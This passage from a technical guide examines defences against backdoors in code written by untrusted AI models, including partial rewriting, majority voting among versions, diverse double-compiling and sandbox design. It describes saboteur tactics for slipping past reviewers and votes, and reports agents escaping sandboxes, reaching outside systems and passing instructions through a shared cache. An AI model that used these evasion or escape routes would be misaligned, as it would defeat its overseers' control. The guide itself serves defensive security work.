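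Hacktron sells security audits, so it benefits from alarming results, but Cloudflare did fix the reported problems. Hacktron also says first versions written by people are just as fragile. The missing rule is similar to the one about suspended accounts in the login example, and more tests of normal behaviour probably wouldn't have restored it. Before discarding the original code, a team could have a trusted model list every check and restriction in it, and have a person decide which belong in the requirement. The person would also see any odd exceptions a saboteur had added.

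### Rewriting everything or only part of it

A team that rewrites only the changes a reviewer flags keeps more of the stronger model's work. Suppose the untrusted model solves 80% of tasks and the trusted model's rewrites solve 65%. The team rewrites a share s of the tasks. These contain a share c of the backdoors, and a share r of those survive the rewrite. Then

Tasks solved = (1 − s) × 80% + s × 65%

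Backdoors that get through = (1 − c) + c × r

If the reviewer flags 10% of tasks, the team still solves 78.5%. If those tasks contain 90% of the backdoors and 20% of them survive rewriting, 28% of all backdoors get through, which is the 10% that the reviewer missed plus the 18% that survived.

| Policy | Tasks solved | Backdoors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite nothing | 80% | 100% |
| Rewrite the flagged 10%, with 90% of backdoors flagged | 78.5% | 28% |
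| Rewrite the flagged 10%, with 50% of backdoors flagged | 78.5% | 60% |
| Rewrite everything | 65% | 20% |

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that flagged tasks are no harder than the others. Selective rewriting stops 72% of the backdoors and lowers usefulness by 1.5 percentage points. Rewriting the rest stops only another 8% and lowers usefulness by a further 13.5 points. But selective rewriting again depends on detecting backdoors. If the saboteur learns to avoid the reviewer and the share of backdoors flagged drops to 50%, more than twice as many get through. The team wouldn't notice, because it would still solve 78.5% of its tasks.

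Rewriting everything is also a poor choice on these numbers if the trusted model could solve the same 65% of tasks from the requirement alone, because the team could then drop the untrusted model and avoid its backdoors. Rewriting everything makes sense only if the untrusted code helps the trusted model solve more tasks. If the trusted model solved 75% of tasks with that code, the team would have to choose between solving 75% with some surviving backdoors and solving 65% with none from the untrusted model.

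The 20% survival rate may be too low for editing. If backdoors survived as often as the vulnerabilities in the translation study by Chang and colleagues, 69% would get through with selective rewriting and 65% with everything rewritten. Even a perfect reviewer would then hardly help, and the team would do better to change how it rewrites the code, for example by regenerating small functions instead of translating them.

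A team can also decide in advance which code to rewrite, such as everything that handles logins, payments or permissions, instead of relying on a reviewer's suspicions. Small, well-tested parts are a sensible place to start. Willison (2026) describes how the developers of the web browser Ladybird began moving it to Rust with AI help, starting with parts of its JavaScript engine that were relatively self-contained and had extensive tests. A saboteur can't keep the chosen code from being rewritten by making it look harmless, but it can put the backdoor in code the team didn't choose.

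## Comparing several independently written versions

When no trusted model can write or rewrite a function well, a team can collect several versions from untrusted authors and compare what they do. If only one version contains a backdoor, its answer will differ from the others when something triggers the backdoor. The team doesn't have to trust any one author, but it must assume that the authors haven't all gone wrong in the same way.

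### Three ways to use several versions

Resampling, the simplest method, means asking the same model for the same code again, then comparing the answers or choosing among them. It assumes that the model's faults vary from one answer to the next. A team can instead ask models from different developers, which assumes only that different models have different faults.

In both cases the team usually ends up running one version. In N-version programming, the team runs all the versions side by side on every input, and a small program called a voter passes on the majority's answer. The versions can come from one model or several, so the assumption about faults is the same. The team also has to trust the voter and stop the versions from interfering with it or with each other.

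Researchers have also tried resampling the individual actions of an AI agent, to see whether an unusual action comes up again.

### What a vote is worth

Suppose each of three versions has a probability p of being bad. The majority is bad if exactly two versions are bad or all three are:

P(bad majority) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 10%, this comes to 2.7% + 0.1% = 2.8%. The formula assumes that the versions go bad independently. If they always go bad together, the majority is bad 10% of the time, the same as a single version.

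Three versions sampled from the same untrusted model may not be backdoored independently. A model that backdoors 10% of its code might pick a tenth of its answers at random, or it might backdoor every answer to the tenth of tasks most worth attacking. Resampling helps only if the choice is random, and a model attempting sabotage has good reason to choose by task. If it targets a login check, all three versions will contain a backdoor. Because the same model wrote them from the same request, it may also have chosen the same secret value each time, and the voter would then receive three matching wrong answers when someone enters that value.

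Backdoors coincide much less easily than honest mistakes. If two of the three login checks each accept a different secret value, an attacker who enters either value is accepted by one check and rejected by the other two. Two saboteurs can outvote an honest version only if they choose the same trigger, either by coordinating or by thinking alike.

### Programmers who made the same mistakes

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same requirements, without discussing the work with each other. The programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

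The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 tests with more than one failure. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the failures were independent.

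About half of the faults the researchers found appeared in two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Programmers from different universities also had faults in common. The researchers suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. They don't blame the requirement, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

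Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had originally claimed only that voting may improve reliability by less than the theory predicts, and they explicitly didn't conclude that it never works.

More testing can't fully establish that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Similarly, two versions can agree on every test and still share a backdoor with a rare trigger.

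### Language models share mistakes too

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, 27 of those 48 never failed. At least two programs failed on 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

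Most of the faulty programs had the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Using different agent software helped only slightly. When two programs both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent software and 55% of pairs from different agent software.

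Voting still reduced errors a good deal. A single program failed 387 of the million tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131. The researchers tried all 17,296 groups of three, and 68% never failed. The remaining groups failed about 416 tests on average, nearly all of the 429 tests that at least two programs failed. Voting removed most of the scattered errors but made almost no difference when two programs in a group had the common mistake.

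Voting helped less in a study of weaker models on a wider range of problems. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Programs that had passed a few basic tests were fully correct 88% of the time on average, and a vote among three raised this to 90%. That was 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all three programs came from the same model, that share fell to 27%. As a rough estimate, applying these shares to the earlier example would put the chance of a bad majority at about 6.9% with mixed models and 8.1% with one model, compared with 2.8% if failures were independent.

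Changing the prompt made little difference, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, where a second version would be most useful. No combination of models beat the best single model, which was correct 98% of the time. The study left out the largest models, so the absolute scores are probably out of date.

Similar patterns appear outside programming:

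- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and random choice would have given 33%.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.
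- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical range it gives for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

It's unclear whether better models will make more independent errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers, but Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so both results could be right.

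None of these studies involved sabotage. Models from different developers seem much less likely to plant the same secret password than to make the same geometrical mistake, unless one was trained on the other's output or an attacker tampered with both. But a saboteur could deliberately make a mistake that honest models often make by accident. If most models omit the check that refuses a login when the account lookup fails, a saboteur can leave it out on purpose, and the backdoor will pass a majority vote because most of the honest versions have the same flaw.

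### Comparing before release or voting at run time

A team can compare versions before release by running them on many test inputs and investigating any disagreement. The team doesn't need to know the right answers in advance, so it can easily run a very large number of tests. But if two versions have the same fault, they will agree on the wrong answer and the test will pass. In Case B, the comparison exposes the backdoor only if one of the tests contains the secret value, and random tests almost certainly won't.

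With voting at run time, nobody has to guess the trigger. The system sends every login to all three versions. When an attacker enters the secret value, the backdoored version accepts it and the other two reject it, so the voter refuses the login. The voter can also record the disagreement, which shows the team the secret value and which version accepted it. This is the main reason to keep several versions running instead of choosing one before release.

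For a login check, the team may prefer a voter that lets a user in only if all three versions agree, rather than one that follows the majority. The table assumes that each version has a 10% chance of containing the backdoor, that every backdoored version accepts the same secret value, and that each version mistakenly refuses 1 in 1,000 legitimate logins, independently of the others.

| Rule for letting a user in | Attacker gets in, if versions are independent | Attacker gets in, if all are backdoored together | Legitimate logins refused |
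|---|---|---|---|
| A single version accepts | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Two of three accept | 2.8% | 10% | 0.0003% |
| All three accept | 0.1% | 10% | 0.3% |

Requiring every version to agree before letting a user in is safer against attackers, but it refuses more legitimate users. It also lets one sabotaged version lock everybody out.

Some safety systems require agreement between just two versions. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, whose wing flaps and slats were controlled by two programs on different processors. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Two versions are enough here because these systems can stop safely. A system that has to keep running needs a third version, or some other way to decide which answer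 is right.

### Why agreement doesn't stop Case A

The malicious package in Case A returned correct results while the theft took place, so a voter that compares only results would not have detected it. Even if the results had differed, the payload would have run before the voter compared them.

Running more versions can increase the risk from side-effect payloads, because a payload in one version can do harm even if most versions are clean. If each of three versions independently has a 10% chance of containing such a payload, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, nearly triple the risk of running a single version.

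Running each version in its own sandbox solves this problem, because the version can receive the input and return an answer but can't reach the network, the files or the other versions. Without isolation, a version could also tamper with the voter or copy its wrong answer into another version's memory. If a component needs files or connections, the voter can compare the versions' requests before they are carried out and block a connection that only one of the three requested.

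Comparing versions before release wouldn't have exposed the attack in Case A either, because the payload ran only in release builds of one wallet. If the team had run the comparison on the real release build without isolating it, the attack could have started during the comparison.

### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

Compilers allow a much stricter comparison, which counters the attack Ken Thompson described in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). In that attack, a compromised compiler recognizes two programs. When it compiles the Unix login command, it adds a known password that works for any user, much like Case B. When it compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both tricks into the copy. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, because each compiler inserts the tricks into the next. According to Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through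 Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), Thompson got another group at Bell Labs to use such a compiler, and the group never noticed.

Recompiling the compiler from clean source therefore doesn't help if the old compiler does the work. Reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same program, don't help either if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, brings in a second compiler from a different source:

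1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the suspect compiler and check that the result is identical to the suspect. This shows that the process is repeatable, though a malicious compiler can pass.
2. Compile the same source with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler whose machine instructions will look different from the suspect's, but which should behave as the source describes.
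3. Use the new compiler to compile the same source again.
4. Compare this final program with the suspect, bit for bit.

Let s be the source code, A the suspect and T the second compiler, and write c(s, X) for the program that compiler X produces from s. The test is whether

c(s, c(s, T)) = A

The suspect compiler never runs in steps 2 and 3, so it can't influence the final program. If A matches its source, A and the new compiler behave identically, so they must produce identical programs from identical input. If A contains something its source doesn't, the two programs will differ.

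This argument depends on four assumptions. The second compiler and the machines used for the test must not contain a backdoor that affects the result in the same way as the suspect's. The second compiler must interpret the source code as the suspect does. Settings that affect the output must be the same, and the suspect's source must describe a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. The second compiler can be very slow, and it can even have its own backdoors as long as they don't alter the result. To make a shared backdoor less likely, Wheeler suggests using a compiler written long before the suspect, or running the test on a different type of computer.

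An accidental bug can make the comparison fail. When Wheeler first tried the method on a small compiler called tcc, using GCC as the second compiler, the programs didn't match. He traced the difference to a bug in how tcc converted certain numbers and to two bytes of memory that tcc had never set. Both were harmless, and the programs matched exactly after he corrected them. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), adds a formal proof and applies the method to GCC and to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

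This test needs much less independence than a vote does. A single difference fails it, so an error in one compiler makes the team investigate and can't be outvoted. However, a match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. If the source contains a backdoor, both programs will too. The assembler or the operating system could also be corrupted, so a thorough team checks them as well.

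### Having models rank each other's code

Two models almost never write identical code, so a team can't compare their programs bit for bit. McDanel instead proposes a statistical comparison, in which several models each write a solution to the same request. Each model then calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the other solutions, and the team uses the solution to which the other models assign the highest probability.

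Models write code in short pieces called tokens. Let L(cᵢ, Mⱼ) be the average logarithm of the probability that model Mⱼ assigns to each token of solution cᵢ. With n models, the score is

score(cᵢ) = −[1 / (n − 1)] × Σ L(cᵢ, Mⱼ), summed over every model j except i

The lowest score wins. If one model has added something malicious, the others should find that part surprising, which raises the score.

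McDanel states two assumptions. The models must have different origins, so that they don't all have the same hidden vulnerability, and the malicious part must be large relative to the whole solution. Case B violates the second assumption. Suppose 10 of the login code's 500 tokens make up the backdoor. If an ordinary token adds 0.5 to the score's total and a backdoor token adds 5, the backdoor raises the average only from 0.50 to 0.59. These figures are invented, but an unusual variable name used throughout the code could easily raise the average as much. Scoring the most surprising stretch of code instead of the average would be more sensitive, but it would probably also reject more honest code.

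The proposal also favours ordinary-looking code, which a careful saboteur would try to write. McDanel reports no experiment, so this work doesn't show how often the ranking would reject a backdoor.

### Computation and legitimate differences

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one. Language models have made writing them far cheaper, but running three versions still takes about three times the computation, and the voter often has to wait for the slowest version, or at least for the second to finish. Each later change to the requirements also has to be made in every version.

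Dealing with differences between correct versions can take more effort than the computation. Two programs may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results because of rounding. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers approximately, so that such differences wouldn't count as failures. Ron and colleagues found programs that failed in borderline cases even with that function, because they compared the angle on the other side of the line. If the voter ignores small differences, a saboteur can write a payload that stays within the tolerance, for example by taking a tiny amount from every payment.

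Some tasks have many right answers. Several delivery routes can be equally short, so three good planners might return three different ones, leaving the voter without a majority. Instead of voting, the team could have a trusted program check each route for missed addresses and choose the shortest valid one. Programs that store data are also hard to compare, because one disagreement can leave their records different from then on.

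For these reasons, Knight and Leveson expected projects to duplicate only their most critical functions. A login check suits this well because it's small, it has one right answer for each input, and refusing the login is usually safe when the versions disagree. Voting is most useful when no trusted model can write the function and the team has capable models from several developers but can't vouch for any of them.

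## Running the code in a sandbox

Every method described so far can let some backdoors into the code a team runs. A sandbox can still stop a backdoor's payload, because it blocks forbidden requests from benign and malicious code alike.

### What the boundary has to do

In 1972 James Anderson wrote a security study for the US Air Force that set out three requirements for any mechanism controlling what a program may access. The mechanism must check every access, be impossible for the program to tamper with, and be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

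Some so-called sandboxes fail the first requirement. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a scale that grades a boundary's strength from 0 to 4. A traffic filter that a program can bypass by ignoring a setting gets a 1. A restriction that the operating system enforces and nobody can lift once it applies gets a 3.

Exceptions can also undo a strong boundary. *How we contain Claude across products*, from Anthropic, explains that in its coding agent, Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the boundary for each command. Someone who misleads the user or the model can therefore get a command to run outside the sandbox. In the first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, no component could grant an exception.

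Anderson's third requirement concerns the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. A bug anywhere in it could break the boundary, and a smaller base has fewer places for bugs.

A boundary can block every forbidden file and connection and still let information out. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who gives private data to somebody else's program and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data on. He described three kinds of channel:

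- Storage channels are places where the program can leave data for another program to read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example was the bill for its services, which could encode some of the customer's data.
- Covert channels aren't meant to carry information at all. A program could vary how heavily it loads the computer, for example, while another program measures the load.

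Lampson also observed that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too.

The speed of a channel determines how much it matters. At one bit a second, leaking a 256-bit private key takes a little over four minutes, while leaking a gigabyte of source code takes about 250 years. A team can therefore deal with slow channels mainly by keeping small, valuable secrets out of the sandbox. In OpenAI's tests, agents in separate virtual machines on the same computer signaled to each other through the shared hardware when asked to, mostly over slow channels, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*.

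In Case B, the wrong "yes" leaves through a legitimate channel, which is why a sandbox can't block it.

### Six kinds of boundary

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles files, memory and network connections for every program. Programs get access to these resources by making system calls to the kernel.

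A process filter lets the program run directly on the host but restricts its system calls, or the files and connections it can use. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. It lets commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. The package manager Homebrew has run its macOS builds inside such a filter since 2015 (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Manager Sandboxing*). A filter starts almost instantly, but the program still uses the host's kernel.

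A container gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network, but it shares the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can expose the host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) notes that much open-source agent software uses Docker containers because they are fast and compatible. It also cites surveys that list more than 200 weaknesses across the software that containers depend on.

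gVisor is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that does a kernel's job. It handles the sandboxed program's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. Young and colleagues measured the cost in *The True Cost of Containing* (2019). Simple system calls took 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and opening a file took 216 times as long in the worst case. gVisor's developers have since reworked its file handling, so the second figure is probably out of date.

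The effect on a whole program depends on how often it makes system calls. If a share f of its time goes on them and each takes k times as long in the sandbox, then

New run time ÷ old run time = (1 − f) + f × k

When k is 2.2, a program that spends 5% of its time on system calls takes 6% longer to run, and one that spends half its time on them takes 60% longer. gVisor would hardly slow a route planner, but it might noticeably slow a build that opens thousands of small files.

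Sandboxes can also cause compatibility problems, though fewer than they used to. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three AI agents, a web browser, a chat server and the language models in gVisor sandboxes. For one group of services, they had to replace machine names with fixed addresses because gVisor couldn't use the usual name lookup. The post appeared on gVisor's site, and they acknowledge that the setup makes practical sense only as a demonstration.

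A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on hardware simulated by software called a hypervisor. Firecracker, which Amazon built to run customers' code in its cloud, keeps its virtual machines small by simulating only a few devices. *Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020) reported that a machine starts running the customer's code within 125 milliseconds and needs less than 5 MB of extra memory. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU, a general-purpose program for the same job. The trusted computing base also includes the host's kernel and processor, but the sandboxed program has fewer ways to reach them.

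A full virtual machine simulates a whole computer, often including a display and other devices that a build never uses. Cowork's first version ran entirely inside one, which could access only the user's chosen folder and the agent's own settings. Anthropic soon found that any failure while the machine was starting made the product unusable, so it moved the agent's control program outside the machine but still used the machine to run the agent's code. It says this changed security very little. Corporate security teams complained that the boundary also prevented their software from monitoring the agent's activity.

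Separate hardware shares no kernel, memory or processor with the team's other machines. The code can still attack them over the network, so the connection needs its own restrictions. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* advises people who experiment with this popular open-source agent to use a separate machine or a dedicated cloud machine, and to assume that an attacker will eventually control it. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, reports on Guillotine, a more ambitious proposal to develop the hypervisor and the hardware together and add physical safeguards, such as a device that disconnects the network cables.

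| Boundary | What it shares with the host | What must work correctly | Overhead | Fitting use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process filter | Kernel, and any files it doesn't block | Host's kernel, the filter and its rules | Almost none | Extra layer, or quick tasks on a developer's own computer |
| Container | Kernel | Host's kernel and the container software | Short start-up, then nearly full speed | Code the team has some reason to trust |
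| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Kernel, through a limited set of requests | gVisor and the parts of the kernel it uses | System calls 2.2 times slower in 2019 | Untrusted code that mostly computes |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Processor, memory and a few simulated devices | Hypervisor, host's kernel and hardware | Under 125 ms to start and under 5 MB of memory in 2020 | Builds and tests of untrusted code |
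| Full virtual machine | Processor, memory and many simulated devices | Larger hypervisor, host's kernel and hardware | A full system start, plus its own memory and disk | Code that needs a complete desktop or unusual devices |
| Separate hardware | Only the network and any files that people move | Network equipment and the machine's built-in software | A whole extra machine | Code that could do exceptional harm |

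According to Marchand and colleagues, the large companies that run AI models for others usually choose small virtual machines or gVisor. Either is a sensible default for code from an untrusted model. A team can also put one sandbox inside another of a different kind, so that code that escapes the first must also escape the second. This helps much less if both share a kernel, since one kernel bug might defeat both.

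The choice of sandboxing technology often matters less than the parts a team adds to it. Anthropic reports that gVisor, the hypervisor and Linux's system-call filter have all been dependable in its products. The part that failed in its most consequential incident was a network filter it had written itself.

### Setting up a sandbox for builds and tests

Suppose the team has received a package from an untrusted model and wants to build and test it. A reasonable procedure has eight steps:

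1. Start a fresh sandbox from a fixed image, and delete it when the job is finished.
2. Copy in only the files that the job needs. Make the source code and the installed packages read-only, and provide one folder for output.
3. Download packages in a separate step that has network access but doesn't run any of the downloaded code.
4. Turn the network off before building and testing. If a test needs an outside service, allow that service alone.
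5. Use invented passwords and keys that open nothing.
6. Set limits on running time, memory, disk space and the number of processes.
7. Before running the package, check the boundary from the inside by trying to read a forbidden file and to contact an outside server that the team owns. Stop if either attempt succeeds.
8. Export only the expected outputs, and treat them as untrusted.

Homebrew now follows a similar order. According to Nesbitt, who helps maintain it, version 7.0.0, released in September 2026, separates a download phase that can use the network from an installation phase that runs offline and can't change the stored downloads. Many packages run their own scripts during installation, and malicious code in such a script could otherwise use the network. Builds also can't read the user's home folder by default.

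Tests that need the network are harder to sandbox. A team usually lists the permitted addresses, but each address may offer more than the test needs. Anthropic learned this when an outside researcher showed that data could leave Cowork through Anthropic's own service, which Cowork has to contact to work. Anthropic now assumes that permitting an address permits everything a program can do there. Its new filter passes only requests that carry the sandbox's own temporary credential.

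Even a correct list of the services a program may reach doesn't restrict what the program does once it reaches them. Mint's *Your wish is an AI agent's command* describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled somebody else's booking. The industry coalition CoSAI uses the case to argue that a sandbox controls which services an agent can reach but not what it may do with them.

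If a test needs a real key, the key should stay outside the sandbox, and a filter should add it to approved requests as they leave, as Willison describes for several hosted sandboxes.

Time limits stop a program that runs forever, but they are a weak defence against leaks. Willison describes a hosted sandbox from the software company Deno that allows sessions of up to 30 minutes, which is long enough to leak seven 256-bit keys even at one bit a second. A payload can also wait for a later run.

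#### Shared caches

A cache stores downloaded packages or finished parts of a build so that later jobs can reuse them. If an untrusted job can write to a cache that a trusted job reads, the untrusted code can get into the trusted job without breaking through any boundary. In Lampson's terms, the cache is a storage channel.

The team can make the cache read-only for untrusted jobs, or give each untrusted job its own cache and delete it afterwards. Separate caches are slower because each job has to download or build everything again. A read-only cache keeps most of the speed, but a trusted job has to fill it and check each package against a known hash. A matching hash shows that the package is the one the team chose, but the package's original author may still have put a backdoor in it.

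#### Outputs that trusted programs open

The last step is easy to neglect because the untrusted code has stopped running by then. But a program with far more access may soon open a test report, a settings file or a compiled program from the sandbox. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) summarises research in which a coding agent never left its sandbox, but a trusted program outside later ran a file the agent had written.

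Settings files need particular care because development tools often act on them automatically. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three mandatory controls: a ban on writing to settings files, wherever they are, a ban on writing outside the project folder, and restrictions on network connections. Anthropic fixed three flaws in Claude Code by having it process a project's settings only after the user agrees to trust the project.

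Simple output is the safest. If the sandbox should return a number or a short text, a trusted program can check the format and reject anything else. A compiled program can't be checked this way, so the team should run it only inside another sandbox. Perot and Chen did this with a web browser they had reason to be cautious about. They built it inside gVisor, moved the result out, and ran it in gVisor again. The host's container software had to unpack the result between the two sandboxes, so it was also part of the trusted computing base.

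Test results are also outputs, and untrusted code that runs in the same process as its tests may be able to alter the results and report that everything passed. The team can avoid this by keeping the expected answers outside the sandbox. The sandbox receives an input, such as Ada's user name and a wrong access code, and returns the login check's answer. A trusted program outside compares this answer with the expected one and records the result.

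### Why a sandbox for tests doesn't stop Case A

If Copay's developers had tested the malicious version of event-stream in a perfect sandbox, with no network, no real credentials and a fresh machine for every run, the tests would have passed. The hidden code did nothing in test builds, so the sandbox would have had nothing to block, and the developers would have put the package into the released wallet.

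*Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) explains that security researchers also use sandboxes to watch what suspicious programs try to do. Such researchers would probably have missed this attack too, because nothing in their sandbox would have triggered it.

A sandbox around the release build would have helped more. During that build, the malicious code copied itself into another library. A sandbox that kept the installed packages read-only would probably have blocked the change. But a build has to write its own output, so a saboteur that expected this restriction could try to alter the output instead.

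The theft took place on users' phones and computers, so only a boundary around the running wallet could have blocked it. If the wallet had been able to contact only the servers it needed, the package couldn't have sent the private keys straight to the attacker's server. But a wallet must be able to send Bitcoin, so code that held the keys could still have sent a payment to the attacker through the permitted servers. To prevent that, the developers would have had to keep the package away from the keys, which requires boundaries between the components inside the program.

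The example suggests that production should have a boundary at least as tight as the one used for testing. Each permission that exists only in production lets a payload do something it couldn't do during the tests, which gives an attacker a reason to delay it until then. Common tools don't follow this rule. Nesbitt points out that programs installed through Homebrew run with all the user's permissions, however carefully Homebrew sandboxed the build. In the release notes, Homebrew's developers warn that sandboxing "cannot make untrusted software safe to run".

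Some products keep the boundary in place. According to Mint, Meta runs its personal agent, Muse, in an isolated virtual machine, and a separate system controls every request the agent makes to the internet. A team can do the same for a server program by leaving it in the kind of sandbox used for its tests and adding only the connections its job requires. The overhead then applies to every request instead of only to tests, so it is worth measuring on the real workload before choosing a boundary.

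### Breaches and connections left open

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, built a benchmark of 18 tasks in which a model tries to get out of a container. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, saturated this public set, and the researchers have kept a second set private. Each container had a known weakness, so the result shows that a team can't rely on a capable model to overlook a mistake in the set-up. It doesn't show that models can escape from a container that is correctly configured and fully up to date. The researchers ran every container inside a virtual machine, so that a successful escape led only into another sandbox.

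Agents also reached real outside systems during 2026. Willison (2026) reported in August that even the UK AI Security Institute had accidentally attacked companies during an evaluation. Such incidents have different causes and remedies.

OpenAI's agents breached their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). In September, another OpenAI agent breached a training sandbox, reached the internet and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

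In Anthropic's case, by contrast, a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to a company review that Willison quotes. As a result, Claude gained access to real organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs reviewed. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access and that everything it could reach was part of a simulation.

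A stronger sandbox is the remedy for a breach, but it would have made no difference in Anthropic's case because the connection was open from the start. The check in step 7, which tries to contact an outside server before the run begins, would have helped. It takes a few seconds, and a team can automate it for every job. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a team that only inspects a sample of its logs could easily miss a problem like this.

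### Whether better sandboxes are enough

Some security specialists blame the breaches on poorly built sandboxes. Willison quotes Thomas Ptacek, who believes that even a freely available model from 2025 could escape a sandbox like OpenAI's, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better ones. In TechRadar, the chief executive of Coder argues that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. Coder sells development environments, so it gains if companies agree. In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe also says that known practices would have stopped the incidents, but he limits the claim to AI's abilities now, "or maybe three months ago".

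Others think that an ordinary virtual machine is no longer strong enough, even when it is set up correctly. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, passes on this conclusion from a test that the security company Trail of Bits published in August. The tester expected GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape, but was struck by how often it did. The test supports using a smaller trusted computing base more than it supports giving up on virtual machines, because the tester blames the large amount of software that an off-the-shelf machine exposes, including optional features such as a display. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the agent froze the computer but didn't escape from Firecracker. This evidence is second-hand and covers one agent with limited time, but it fits Anderson's third requirement.

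Green's account of the Hugging Face incident supports both sides. The agents used flaws that nobody had known about, so careful patching could not have closed them. But OpenAI's staff had noticed a warning sign weeks earlier and not acted on it, and they had left a known flaw unpatched.

All of this evidence comes from live agents, which could explore, read error messages and try again. The agents in the container benchmark had no time pressure and nobody monitoring them, and they succeeded more often with a larger compute budget. Whoever writes a backdoor into finished code, by contrast, has to do so in advance, perhaps without knowing which sandbox it will run in, and each failed attempt may leave a record. A well-configured small virtual machine is therefore probably better at containing a payload hidden in a package than at containing the model that wrote the package. This advantage disappears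 if the payload can call a model over the network, which is another reason to keep the network off.

Green also discusses the services that isolated agents share, a weakness that a stronger virtual machine wouldn't fix. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes how agents in separate sandboxes found that they could leave instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. He compares the cache to the email, chat and shared documents that personal agents use. Even if each sandbox is sound, a payload in one can affect all the others that can write to the same cache.

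The team therefore has to treat every shared service as part of the boundary and check who can write to it and who reads from it. The team can remove a shared cache, though jobs will run somewhat slower. A service the jobs need, such as a package server, should accept changes only from trusted jobs and record every request. It should also run in a sandbox, because a payload that took it over could reach every job that depends on it.

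## Limiting what each software component may do

A sandbox around a whole program has to permit everything any part of the program needs, so sandboxing the Copay wallet couldn't have kept flatmap-stream away from the private keys or the network. A team can avoid this problem by giving each component its own, smaller set of permissions.

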